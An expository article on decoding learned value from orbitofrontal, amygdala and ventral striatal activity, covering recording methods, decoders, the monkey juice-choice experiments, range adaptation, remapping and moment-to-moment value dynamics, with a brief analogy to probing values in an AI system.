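# Decoding learned value from orbitofrontal, amygdala and ventral striatal activity

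## How value is read from brain activity

Neural decoding is the estimation of a variable, such as a movement, an image or the worth of a reward, from recorded brain activity. Decoding value means estimating from the activity alone how much an animal or a person wants something. Researchers have mostly done this in three connected regions: the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) at the front of the brain, the amygdala in the temporal lobe, and the ventral striatum, deep below the cortex. They record activity with electrodes, optical methods or a brain scanner while the subject chooses between rewards or waits for one. They then fit a statistical model, called a decoder, that estimates value from the activity. The measures of preference come from economics, and many of the experimental designs come from the study of animal learning.

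### Three kinds of reading

The word "value" has several meanings, and a recording that reveals one kind of value does not necessarily reveal the others. Subjective value is how much an individual wants an option, inferred from choices and expressed on a single scale. For example, if a thirsty person chooses a glass of water over one slice of cake but chooses two slices over the water, the water is worth between one and two slices to that person at that moment.

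Outcome identity is which reward a person expects. A person who hears the tap run expects water, not cake, whether they are parched or have just drunk a litre. Drive-specific value is the worth of an outcome given the current level of the need it serves, which for water is thirst. After two glasses of water, more water is worth much less to the person, while the cake is about as attractive as before.

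*Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* (Wassum, 2022) explains why a brain would need this detail. Someone who had tacos for lunch wants them less at dinner but wants pizza or sushi as much as ever, so the brain must have learned which food each option leads to, not only that it leads to "something good".

Experiments should be able to distinguish these signals. A signal for subjective value should reach the same level for the glass of water and for the smallest amount of cake the person would accept in exchange, while an identity signal should still differ between the two. Drive-specific value is harder to isolate because the water's subjective value also falls when thirst does, and can fall for unrelated reasons, such as the water being warm. To isolate it, the experimenter has to change the person's thirst while keeping the options the same.

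### The three regions

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, just behind the eyes. It receives input from the ends of the pathways for sight, taste, smell, touch and hearing. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex*, a 2020 review, neurons at the ends of those pathways represent what a stimulus is, regardless of its reward value. For example, the visual area that represents objects represents a food whether or not the monkey has eaten its fill of it. That makes the OFC an early place to look for value rather than identity. The OFC also has two-way connections with the amygdala and the thalamus, and sends fibres to the striatum. Its function is disputed, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) sets out two leading theories. One is that the OFC represents the values of options, and the other is that it represents a map of the current task,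 meaning the situations that can arise and what leads to what, with value as one component of each situation.

The amygdala is in the temporal lobe. Its basolateral part (BLA) receives dense input from the sensory thalamus and the cortex, and sends one-way projections to the striatum and the central nucleus of the amygdala. The BLA has two-way connections with both the medial and the lateral OFC, but few BLA cells project to both. Wassum proposes that the connections with the lateral OFC help an animal represent which reward is coming, while those with the medial OFC help it represent what that reward is worth. Identity and value would then rely on partly separate connections.

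The ventral striatum includes the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring parts of the caudate nucleus and putamen. No change in cell type or chemistry marks its border with the dorsal striatum, so *Neuroanatomy of Reward* (2011) defines it by its inputs from the amygdala, the hippocampus, the OFC and other frontal areas that deal with reward. It also receives fibres from dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain and projects back to them. In *The Reward Circuit*, Haber and Knutson (2009) trace the rest of the loop from the ventral striatum to the ventral pallidum and midbrain, then through the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex. They also caution that brain scans in people cannot match the anatomical detail of tracing studies in animals. A human result labelled "ventral striatum" is therefore less anatomically precise than a monkey result with the same label.

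### What each method measures

An electrode picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another. The researcher counts one neuron's spikes in a set window, such as the half second after an offer appears, to get a firing rate. Spike timing is accurate to the millisecond, but the cell's location is less certain. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (Arruda Da Costa E. Silva, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used probe that resolved spikes from cells within about 100 micrometres of its shank. Electrodes also record only a sparse sample of neurons, biased towards active ones, and researchers have difficulty being sure they have found the same cell again the next day.

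Calcium imaging records many neurons at once but with limited timing precision. When a neuron spikes, calcium flows into it and makes a protein that the experimenter has introduced glow more brightly. With a microscope, the experimenter can follow hundreds of neurons at once, restrict the view to one genetic type, and return to the same cells for weeks. The newest family of these proteins reaches half its peak brightness about 5 milliseconds after a spike and can separate pairs of spikes at rates of up to 50 per second, though some neurons briefly fire at more than 400 spikes per second. Two-photon microscopes usually give sharp images only down to about half a millimetre, so imaging structures as deep as the amygdala requires implanting a small lens, which damages the tissue beside it.

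Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared calcium imaging with electrode recordings on one task in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited a little over a second, and licked left or right to report it. In the frontal motor cortex, 31% of neurons recorded with electrodes switched their preference between left and right during the trial. Imaging with slower calcium indicators showed such a switch in only 4 or 5%. Algorithms that estimate spikes from fluorescence recovered at best about half of the missing switching neurons. The study did not concern value, but imaging of this kind could also misclassify a neuron that follows the offers first and the chosen option a moment later.

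Fibre photometry uses the same glowing proteins without forming an image. An optical fibre, typically 100 to 200 micrometres thick, collects the light from all labelled cells near its tip. Kielbinski and Bernacka (2024), in *Fiber photometry in neuroscience research*, compare the result to a film made of single-pixel frames. The method works well in deep regions of freely moving animals. But the brightness depends on how much protein the cells make and where they lie in the cone of light, so the signal has no absolute units. Researchers can interpret a rise after a cue, but they generally can't conclude anything from one animal's signal being twice another's. If half the cells near the tip raise their firing for water while the other half lower it, the changes may cancel out in the signal.

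Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) because it needs no surgery. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, and it divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a 2013 review, reports that voxels are usually several millimetres in size and that the response peaks four to five seconds after the neural event. *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* (2024) cites work in which, despite this delay, the signal tracked stimuli that changed as fast as 0.75 times per second. Even so, responses to the offer, the decision and the reward tend to overlap unless the experimenter spaces these events out.

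Older fMRI analyses averaged all the voxels in a region and tested whether the average rose or fell. Multivoxel pattern analysis fits a decoder to the pattern across voxels, so it can distinguish water from cake even in a region where the average is the same for both. But it can miss information that single neurons carry. Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, applied pattern analysis to fMRI and single-neuron data from the same monkey brain areas. Both kinds of data revealed the angle from which a face was shown. The face's identity could be decoded well from single neurons in the anterior areas but not from the fMRI patterns, because the neurons that carried identity were only weakly clustered. If neurons for water and neurons for cake are similarly intermingled in the OFC, fMRI could miss outcome identity that single-neuron recordings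 would detect. Failing to decode something with fMRI is therefore weak evidence that the brain doesn't represent it.

### Encoding models and decoders

An encoding model predicts activity from value. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

firing rate = baseline + slope × value + noise

A neuron's slope measures how strongly its activity varies with value. A neuron with a baseline of zero and a slope of 5 should fire 5 spikes per second for an option worth one slice of cake and 10 for an option worth two.

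A decoder works in the opposite direction and predicts value from activity, usually from many neurons together. The linear decoder is the commonest kind:

estimated value = w·r + b

Here r is the list of firing rates, w is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and b is a constant. The term w·r is the sum of each rate times its weight. If neuron A fires at 10 spikes per second and neuron B at 4, then r = (10, 4). If fitting has produced w = (0.2, −0.1) and b = 0, the estimate is 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. On the scale of the earlier example, the water is worth 1.6 slices of cake.

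Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel with no information about the variable, because that channel helps to cancel noise. Suppose neuron A fires 5 spikes per second for each unit of value, plus 2 more because the person is alert. Neuron B does not respond to value and fires 4 spikes per second because of the same alertness. When value is 1.6, A fires 10 spikes per second. A's rate alone would give an estimate of 2.0, which is too high, and subtracting a tenth of B's rate corrects it to 1.6. If alertness rises by half, the rates become 11 and 6, and the estimate is still 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6. B's negative weight therefore does not show that B fires less when value is high. Decoder weights are a poor guide to which neurons carry value, and an encoding model for each neuron is better suited to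 finding them.

Decoding outcome identity requires a classifier, which computes the same weighted sum and outputs "water" if the sum is above a threshold and "cake" if it is below. Decoders can also be nonlinear. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) found that neural networks and similar methods clearly outperformed traditional ones on recordings from motor cortex, somatosensory cortex and hippocampus. Many neuroscientists still prefer linear decoders when they want to understand a region, because a single downstream neuron could in principle compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

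Researchers test a decoder on trials that were not used to fit its weights, because a decoder can fit noise. With as many neurons as trials, a linear decoder can usually fit every trial perfectly even if the activity is unrelated to value. In cross-validation, researchers might divide 100 trials into five sets of 20, fit the weights on four sets, predict the fifth, and repeat until each set has been the test set once. They then average the five scores and compare the result with chance, the score a decoder would get with no information. For two equally frequent outcomes, chance is 50%. If water came on 80 of the 100 trials, a decoder that always predicted water would be right 80% of the time, so a score of 80% would be no better than chance. For a continuous quantity such as subjective value, a natural baseline is the error from guessing the average value on every trial.

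Passing that test doesn't show what the decoder has picked up. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with cats and dogs. A decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one of a dog will succeed even on signals from the retina, because any two pictures produce different signals there. Only success with new cats and new dogs suggests that a brain region represents the categories. The problem is harder for value. If a thirsty person always prefers water to cake, a decoder trained on the two may be reading value or identity, and held-out data from the same experiment can't separate them. The experimenter has to vary each outcome's value, by changing the amount offered or the person's thirst, or train the decoder on drinks and test it on food.

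### Decodable and used

An experimenter may be able to decode a signal from a brain region even if the brain makes no use of it. Glaser and colleagues give the example of the retina. A powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal activity, which contains all the available visual information, but nobody thinks the retina's function is to classify images.

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) make a general argument against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Defenders of the dictum reason that a linear decoder resembles a neuron that sums its inputs, so if the decoder can extract the information, the neuron can too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will exploit any difference between conditions, including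 differences that play no part in the brain's own processing. In one fMRI experiment they cite, decoding accuracy was not highest in the region that matters most. Decoders identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but with 65% accuracy from V5 (also called MT), which is specialised for motion.

The brain is more likely to use decoded information if that information is linked to behaviour. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged shapes in a scanner, and the shape's category could be decoded from two visual regions. Only in the lateral occipital cortex was the category decodable on correct trials but not on errors, which makes that region the likelier source of the judgements. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider even this conclusive, since a region may carry information that only correlates with what the brain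 uses elsewhere. Their examples come mostly from fMRI. Recordings of single neurons are less prone to this problem because spikes are the signals other neurons receive, but the experimenter still chooses the decoder's weights.

A decoder may predict value from brain activity that reflects something else. A thirsty person who is offered water may also become more alert, look at the glass for longer and prepare to reach for it, and a decoder could predict value quite well from the activity that accompanies any of these. Weichwald and colleagues (2015) showed in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* that a single model supports an unambiguous causal conclusion only if it is an encoding model from an experiment that controls the stimulus. That conclusion is about how the stimulus affects the brain. To learn how brain activity affects choice, researchers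 have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes.

The designers of a machine with similar parts would face the same issue. PVLV (Primary Value, Learned Value) is a computer model of the dopamine system in which a component named after the amygdala learns the value of cues and one named after the ventral striatum learns to expect outcomes. If engineers built an artificial general intelligence on that plan, they would know in advance where to look for its learned values, and they could record every unit there exactly, with no blurred voxels or missing cells. Their decoders would be what AI researchers call probes. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws this correspondence. Complete recordings would remove most of the measurement problems, but the designers would still have to find out whether the value they decoded was the value that drove the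 machine's actions.

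## Subjective value in single orbitofrontal neurons

Much of the evidence that single OFC neurons encode subjective value comes from monkeys choosing between fruit juices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the first of these experiments in 2006, and several laboratories have since extended it. The experimenters estimate the relative value of two juices from a monkey's choices, then look for neurons whose firing varies with it.

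### The juice-choice experiments

On each trial a monkey looked at the centre of a screen while two offers appeared, one on each side. The colour of the symbols in each offer indicated the type of juice, and the number of symbols indicated the number of drops. The monkey then moved its eyes to one of the offers and received that juice. The experimenters labelled the juices A and B, where A was the one the monkey preferred when the amounts were equal. They varied the amounts from trial to trial, so the monkey often had to choose between a little of A and a lot of B.

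*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes how to measure value from such choices. For each pair of amounts, the researchers calculate the percentage of trials on which the monkey chose B. They order the pairs by the ratio of B to A and fit an S-shaped curve to the percentages. The curve crosses 50% at the indifference point, the ratio at which the monkey is equally likely to choose either juice. In one session this ratio was 4.1, so one drop of A (1A) was worth 4.1 drops of B to that monkey. In units of B, two drops of A were therefore worth 8.2, and three drops of B (3B) were worth 3.

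The monkey in that session didn't always take the better option. 1A is worth more than 3B, yet on some trials the monkey took 3B. On others it took 1A when it could have had 6B. The steepness of the curve measures how consistent the choices are. Barretto-García, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2024), in *Neuronal activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between three options*, used a formula that for two juices becomes:

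probability of choosing B = V_B^η / (V_A^η + V_B^η)

V_A and V_B are the values of the two offers, and η (eta) is the consistency of the choices. If η were 5, the monkey would take 3B over 1A on about 17% of trials, and 6B over 1A on about 87%. If η were 10, it would take 3B over 1A on only 4% of trials. The indifference point is 4.1 either way, because it depends on the whole curve. A monkey that chooses 3B on a single trial may therefore still value 1A more highly.

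While the monkeys chose, the experimenters recorded from individual neurons in the central OFC and tested which variable best explained each neuron's firing rate. The candidates included the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, three variables explained the population significantly better than the others, and they define three classes of cell:

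- Offer value cells follow the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it.
- Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes.
- Chosen juice cells fire at one rate when the monkey takes A and at another when it takes B, regardless of the amount.

In both value classes, some cells fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly. The table gives the quantity each kind of cell should follow in the session above, with values in drops of B.

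| Offers and choice | Offer value A cell | Offer value B cell | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A against 3B, takes A | 4.1 | 3 | 4.1 | A |
| 1A against 3B, takes B | 4.1 | 3 | 3 | B |
| 1A against 4B, takes B | 4.1 | 4 | 4 | B |
| 1A against 6B, takes B | 4.1 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2A against 6B, takes A | 8.2 | 6 | 8.2 | A |

In the first two rows the offers are the same and only the choice differs, so the offer value cells should not change.

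A chosen value cell should respond almost identically when the monkey takes 1A and when it takes 4B, although the second reward has four times the volume and a different taste. Suppose such a cell has a baseline of 5 spikes per second and adds 2 for each unit of value. It fires 13.2 spikes per second for 1A and 13.0 for 4B, a difference that variation between trials would hide. For 3B it fires 11. A cell that encoded volume would fire very differently for 1A and 4B, and a cell that encoded taste would fire at the same rate for 3B and 4B.

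Neurons' responses are close to the straight-line relation in this example. Rustichini and colleagues examined 447 offer value responses and found that some curved slightly upwards and others slightly downwards, with little curvature on average, even though the experimenters had offered small amounts much more often than large ones. In one session of 247 trials, a single drop of A was on offer 68% of the time. Sensory neurons in some regions devote more of their firing range to common stimuli, but the OFC cells did not, which makes them easier to read with a linear decoder.

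These cells are common in the central OFC. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, recorded 718 neurons in one set of sessions, and the firing of 504 of them (70%) varied with the offers and choices. In a separate data set, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. A response is the activity of one neuron in one time window, so one neuron can contribute several. Sorting neurons into the classes involves some error. When Xie and Padoa-Schioppa offered the same two juices in two successive blocks of trials, some neurons fell into different classes in the two blocks.

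The monkeys' cells tracked the value of a particular juice, such as apple, whether it was on the left or the right. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same three classes of cell in mice, but the mouse cells represented the options by location.

The offer value cells encode the inputs a decision would need, and the other two classes encode its result, which led Padoa-Schioppa to propose that the OFC itself makes the choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* supports this with evidence from electrical stimulation. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view for rats in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*.

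The method could be called circular because it defines value by choices and then searches for neurons that correlate with those choices. Economists faced a similar difficulty and largely gave up on value as a measurable quantity, keeping only the order of preferences. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that the recordings can resolve this problem. Once neurons reliably follow the values inferred from choices, researchers can use their firing as a separate estimate of value and compare it with choices in new situations, provided that the relation between firing and value still holds there.

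### A scale or a ranking

The 2006 results did not show whether an offer value cell's firing depends on how much a juice is worth or only on whether it is the better of the two. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested this in a study published online in 2007 and in print in 2008. They used three juices, A, B and C in order of preference, and mixed trials with different pairs in the same session. Juice B is the worse option against A and the better one against C, so a cell that followed rank should fire differently for the same amount of B in the two pairings.

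The cells responded to juice B the same way whichever juice was the alternative, a property known as menu invariance. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains it with a restaurant menu on which a diner prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon. The neurons would respond to steak the same way whether the other dish was salmon or lobster.

Menu invariance would explain why choices are usually transitive. If each juice has one value whatever the alternative, an animal that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Preferring C to A instead would require the value of at least one juice to change with the menu. If the values also lie on a scale, and 1A is worth 2B and 1B is worth 3C, then 1A should be worth 6C, whereas a ranking implies only that A is preferred to C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that behavioural economists can design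 choices in which people violate transitivity, and consider the limits of menu invariance a question for further experiments.

### Combining several determinants

An offer's value depends on more than juice type and amount. If OFC neurons carry subjective value, they should also respond to the other factors, in proportion to how much each affects the animal's choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review several tests of this. In one, monkey OFC neurons responded in opposite directions to a larger reward and to a longer wait for it. In others, firing reflected the trade-off between the amount of juice and the effort needed to get it. Male macaques in another experiment gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and their OFC neurons followed the value implied by that trade. In rat studies, however, separate groups of cells responded to the amount of food and to the delay.

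Risk provides a more exact test because it separates the objective worth of an offer from its worth to the animal. Barretto-García and colleagues recorded 1,466 OFC neurons while two monkeys chose among up to three offers that differed in flavour, amount and probability of delivery. They defined value as

V = ρ × p^γ × q

where q is the amount, p is the probability, ρ (rho) is the relative value of the juice, and γ (gamma) is the monkey's attitude to risk. Take a juice with ρ = 1 and an offer of four drops with a 50% chance of delivery. The expected quantity is two drops. For a monkey with γ = 1, the gamble is worth exactly that. For a monkey that likes risk, with γ = 0.5, it is worth about 2.8 drops, so the monkey would prefer it to two certain drops. Subjective value explained the neurons' responses better than expected quantity did. This is good evidence for a subjective signal, since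 a neuron that simply multiplied amount by probability would have favoured the other account.

Combining determinants can produce more than one kind of value cell. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 neurons in monkeys that chose between juices with different action costs. Some neurons followed the value of a particular juice, while others followed the value of the high-cost or the low-cost option, whichever juice it contained. Averaging over all the neurons labelled "offer value" would mix the two kinds.

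### Indifference curves

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at Cambridge used a stricter test, borrowed from economics. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) offered monkeys bundles of the same two drinks in different amounts. In one example, a monkey was as likely to choose 0.3 ml of blackcurrant juice with 0.3 ml of grape juice as 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone, so it was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape.

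Each bundle can be plotted as a point on a graph with the amount of each juice on its own axis. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that the monkey likes equally, and the monkey prefers bundles on curves farther from the origin. The researchers fitted 30 such curves to 545 measured indifference points. A neuron that encodes value should fire at the same rate for all bundles on one curve, and its rate should change steadily from one curve to the next. The most informative comparisons are those in which the preferred bundle contains less of one juice than the other bundle does, because the firing of a neuron that responded only to that juice would put the two bundles in the wrong order.

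The researchers first paired each bundle with an empty alternative, so the monkey had only one real option. Of the 325 neurons that responded to the task, 139 (43%) met all the criteria. Another 68 (21%) failed because their firing changed along a single curve as well as between curves. These neurons responded to what was in the bundle as well as to how much the monkey wanted it. When both options were real, 152 of 391 neurons (39%) met the criteria and 57 (15%) failed for the same reason. The firing of a separate group of 144 neurons followed the amount of only one juice, much like that of offer value cells, although the group's combined activity did follow the curves.

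The researchers counted a neuron's rate as "the same rate along a curve" if they found no statistically significant difference, so a neuron could pass partly because it was noisy. They therefore tested the curves derived from the neurons on 396 new bundles. More than 90% of the 585 responses fell within the 95% confidence interval of the predicted curve. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although some of the 139 neurons may not belong in the group.

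Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also added a third bundle to the menu and then removed it. Of 56 neurons, 30 (54%) responded most strongly to the monkey's favourite bundle both with and without the third bundle. In 16 of those 30, the response to the favourite did not measurably change when the third bundle was removed. In the other 14 the response changed, so the order of their responses was stable but their firing rate was not a fixed measure of value.

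The monkeys' exchange rate between the two juices sometimes changed within a session as they drank, and the researchers discarded the later trials for 163 of the 694 neurons they recorded.

### Range adaptation

The same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and between cars in the afternoon. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and if it used a fixed number of spikes per unit of value, it would either reach its maximum for the cars or barely distinguish the ice creams. OFC neurons instead adjust their slope to the range of values on offer. Padoa-Schioppa described this range adaptation with the formula

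firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V/ΔV

where c₀ is the baseline, Δ is the span of firing rates the neuron uses, V is the value of the offer, and ΔV is the range of values in the current setting. He compared offer value responses from settings with ranges of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 units. The span of firing did not differ significantly among them, so the slope was shallower when the range was wider.

This causes errors in a decoder with fixed weights when the range of values changes. Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 5 spikes per second and can add up to 12 more. When values run from 0 to 4, it adds 3 spikes per second for each unit of value. A decoder calibrated on this range will subtract 5 from the firing rate and divide by 3 to estimate value. If values then run from 0 to 12, the neuron adapts and adds only 1 spike per second for each unit.

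| True value | Rate when range is 0 to 4 | Rate when range is 0 to 12 | Decoder's estimate when range is 0 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 1.33 |
| 6 | not offered | 11 | 2 |
| 12 | not offered | 17 | 4 |

Every estimate in the wider setting is a third of the true value. A rate of 11 spikes per second means a value of 2 in the narrower setting and 6 in the wider one, and the researcher can't tell which is right from this neuron's rate alone. The researcher could easily miss the error, because the decoder still puts the offers in the correct order and its estimates correlate perfectly with true value. To correct the error, the researcher needs to know the range and multiply the estimates by three.

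The monkey's brain would face a similar problem if it compared the uncorrected firing rates of two groups of offer value cells. In an example from Rustichini and colleagues, juice A ranges from 0 to 2 drops and juice B from 0 to 5, so 1A is halfway up its range and produces the same firing rate as 2.5B. Extending B's range to 10 would make 1A match 5B, doubling A's apparent worth relative to B without any change to the juices themselves. To test this, the researchers doubled or halved the range of one juice between two blocks of trials in 220 sessions. If the monkeys had compared uncorrected firing rates, the relative values in the two blocks should have differed by a factor of two, but the average ratio was 1.006.

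Preferences thus stayed the same, which suggests that neurons further along the circuit correct for the adaptation. One proposal is that connections from the offer value cells strengthen as the range widens. If the slope drops to a third and the connections become three times as strong, the total input is unchanged. Adaptation would still reduce mistakes in such a circuit. With a slope fixed for values up to 12, offers between 0 and 4 would use only a third of the neuron's firing range, so random variation in firing would cause more errors. Rustichini and colleagues proved that, for neurons with linear responses, full adaptation with correction gives the highest expected payoff.

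The correction may be less complete for other decisions. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* examined choices involving possible gains and losses, where the range on offer biases what people choose. A model in which OFC neurons adapt as they combine gains and losses into a value predicted both the biases and the neural adaptation. For such choices, a decoder that fully removed the effect of range might remove part of what influenced the choice.

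The size of the error also depends on how many neurons adapt and how quickly. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* found a pattern consistent with adaptive coding in only about 15% of rat lateral OFC neurons, and cited a similar proportion from one monkey study. A decoder that used many neurons, only some of which adapted, would be off by less than a factor of three. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that neurons adapt partly from one trial to the next but need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully, so the correct conversion from firing to value changes during the first minutes in a new setting. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* also found fMRI evidence of adaptation in people choosing between immediate and delayed payments, in a network that included the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex.

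Range adaptation may also explain older recordings in which OFC neurons seemed to rank rewards. The same reward produced different firing when it was the better option in a block of trials than when it was the worse one, as ranking would predict. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that these neurons instead encoded value on a scale that adjusted to the range of values in each block.

### Remapping

Range adaptation changes how many spikes represent a unit of value. Neurons can also remap, so that their firing represents a different juice. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa gave monkeys one pair of juices in the first block of a session and a completely different pair in the second. One cell encoded the value of kiwi punch in the first block and of apple juice in the second. Another switched from peach to cherry. A chosen juice cell that fired strongly when the monkey chose lemon Kool-Aid later fired strongly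 when it chose grape juice.

In spite of this, offer value cells and chosen value cells generally kept their roles. Within statistical error, neurons changed class no more often than in control sessions where the juices stayed the same. Cells that had responded to the preferred juice in the first block mostly switched together to the preferred juice in the second. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that individual neurons are very flexible while the circuit as a whole is "remarkably stable".

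A follow-up experiment with 329 neurons kept one juice in both blocks but changed its rank. The monkeys first chose between juice A and a less preferred juice, B, and then between A and a more preferred juice, C. The cells that had tracked A typically switched to C, and those that had tracked B switched to A. A decoder trained on the first block would therefore mislabel the value of C as the value of A, and the value of A as the value of B, which was no longer on offer.

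This seems to conflict with menu invariance, since the same juice now activates different cells depending on which juice it is paired with. The results probably differ because the 2008 experiment mixed all its pairs in one session, which gave each juice a stable place in a single context, whereas Xie and Padoa-Schioppa changed the context for a whole block. They also caution that cells may be assigned to juices by the range of amounts offered rather than by preference rank, because the preferred juice always came in a smaller range.

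Chosen value cells should be the easiest to decode after a change of juices because their firing is not tied to a particular juice, although they too adapt to the range. To decode offer value cells, a researcher has to work out again which juice each cell follows. Time seems to be less of an obstacle. Using two-photon imaging, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the OFC's representation of the decision variables in mice stayed stable over repeated recordings. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* describes a version of the task for mice under a two-photon microscope, in which an odour's identity signals the juice and its concentration signals the amount.

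## Following value through a single decision

The juice-choice experiments characterised each neuron by its average firing over many trials. A monkey chooses in about half a second, and an average can't show whether it considered the juices one at a time or together. The average also can't show why the monkey takes 3B on one trial and 1A on the next when the offers are the same. Answering these questions requires estimating value at each moment of each trial, which means recording many neurons together.

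### Why one neuron is not enough

A neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial even when the value on offer stays the same. Suppose a neuron fires an average of 5 spikes in half a second for an option worth one unit and 6 for an option worth two, and the count typically varies by about 2. Someone guessing from a single count which option was on offer would be right about 60% of the time. If 25 such neurons vary independently, their average count typically varies by 2/√25, or 0.4 spikes, and a guess based on that average would be right about 89% of the time. The gain is smaller if the neurons vary together, for example because the animal is more alert on some trials.

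The averaging works on a real trial only if the experimenter recorded the neurons simultaneously. Many studies pool neurons from different days and construct artificial trials, combining one neuron's response to a large offer on Monday with another's response to the same offer on Tuesday. Pooling shows how much information a region carries about value, but not what the animal was considering on a particular trial, because the combined responses come from different trials.

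### Alternation between two options

Erin Rich and Joni Wallis tracked value through single choices in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). Two monkeys learned the values of eight pictures, two at each of four levels. At each level, one picture predicted juice at the end of the trial, and the other predicted growth in an on-screen bar that the monkey later exchanged for juice. Most trials showed a single picture, and on the rest the monkey chose between two.

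Rich and Wallis trained their decoder only on the single-picture trials, when they knew which value the monkey was looking at. They then applied it to the choice trials in a series of short time windows, and for each window it produced a probability for each of the four value levels. The invented numbers below show what the output might look like when a monkey chooses between a picture worth 2 and one worth 4.

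| Time after the pictures appear | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Decoded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Option worth 4 |
| 300 ms | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Option worth 2 |
| 400 ms | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | None |
| 500 ms | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Option worth 4 |

Levels 1 and 3 are not on offer, so the rate at which the decoder reports them measures how often it gives a confident reading by chance.

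When the monkey chose between two options, OFC activity alternated between a state that matched one option's value and a state that matched the other's. The pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or vacillate. Averaging over trials would have hidden this alternation, because at any given moment the activity matched one option on some trials and the other on the rest.

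Wallis's laboratory repeated the result with two more monkeys and denser recordings. *Value dynamics affect choice preparation during decision-making* (Balewski, Elston and colleagues, 2023) used 16 pictures that differed in the amount of juice and the probability of getting it. The monkeys picked the better option with a lever on just over 90% of choice trials, typically within 0.44 seconds for one animal and 0.65 for the other. States matching the chosen option were more frequent and lasted longer than states matching the rejected option or a value not on offer. The monkeys responded faster when decoding of the chosen option was stronger, and slower when decoding of the rejected option was stronger.

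Two separate groups of neurons, one for each option, could produce this alternation if they were active in turn. To test this, Balewski and colleagues removed one neuron at a time from the decoder, decoded the state from the remaining neurons, and checked which option's value the removed neuron tracked. It tended to track the same option as the rest, so most value neurons switched from one option to the other during the choice. This seems inconsistent with the offer value cells of the juice-choice experiments, each of which tracks one juice throughout. The difference may be partly due to the tasks. Padoa-Schioppa's monkeys chose between two juices, whereas these monkeys usually chose between different prospects of the same reward, so a cell that tracks one juice would have had two offers to track.

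Eye movements are another possible source of alternation, since a monkey looks at one picture and then at the other. Rich and Wallis found no clear link between the decoded state and gaze, but Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues (2024) did in *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*. Their two monkeys saw one gamble for 0.4 seconds on one side of a screen, waited 0.6 seconds, saw a second gamble on the other side, and waited again before choosing. During the waits, the monkeys often looked at the empty places where the gambles had been. The activity of the 248 recorded OFC neurons reflected the value of the gamble the monkey was looking at, or of the one that had occupied the empty place, even if the other gamble had appeared more recently. The longer a monkey looked at an empty place, the more likely it was to choose the gamble that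 had been there. In this task at least, a decoder trained to estimate "the value of the offer" would give different estimates depending on where the monkey was looking.

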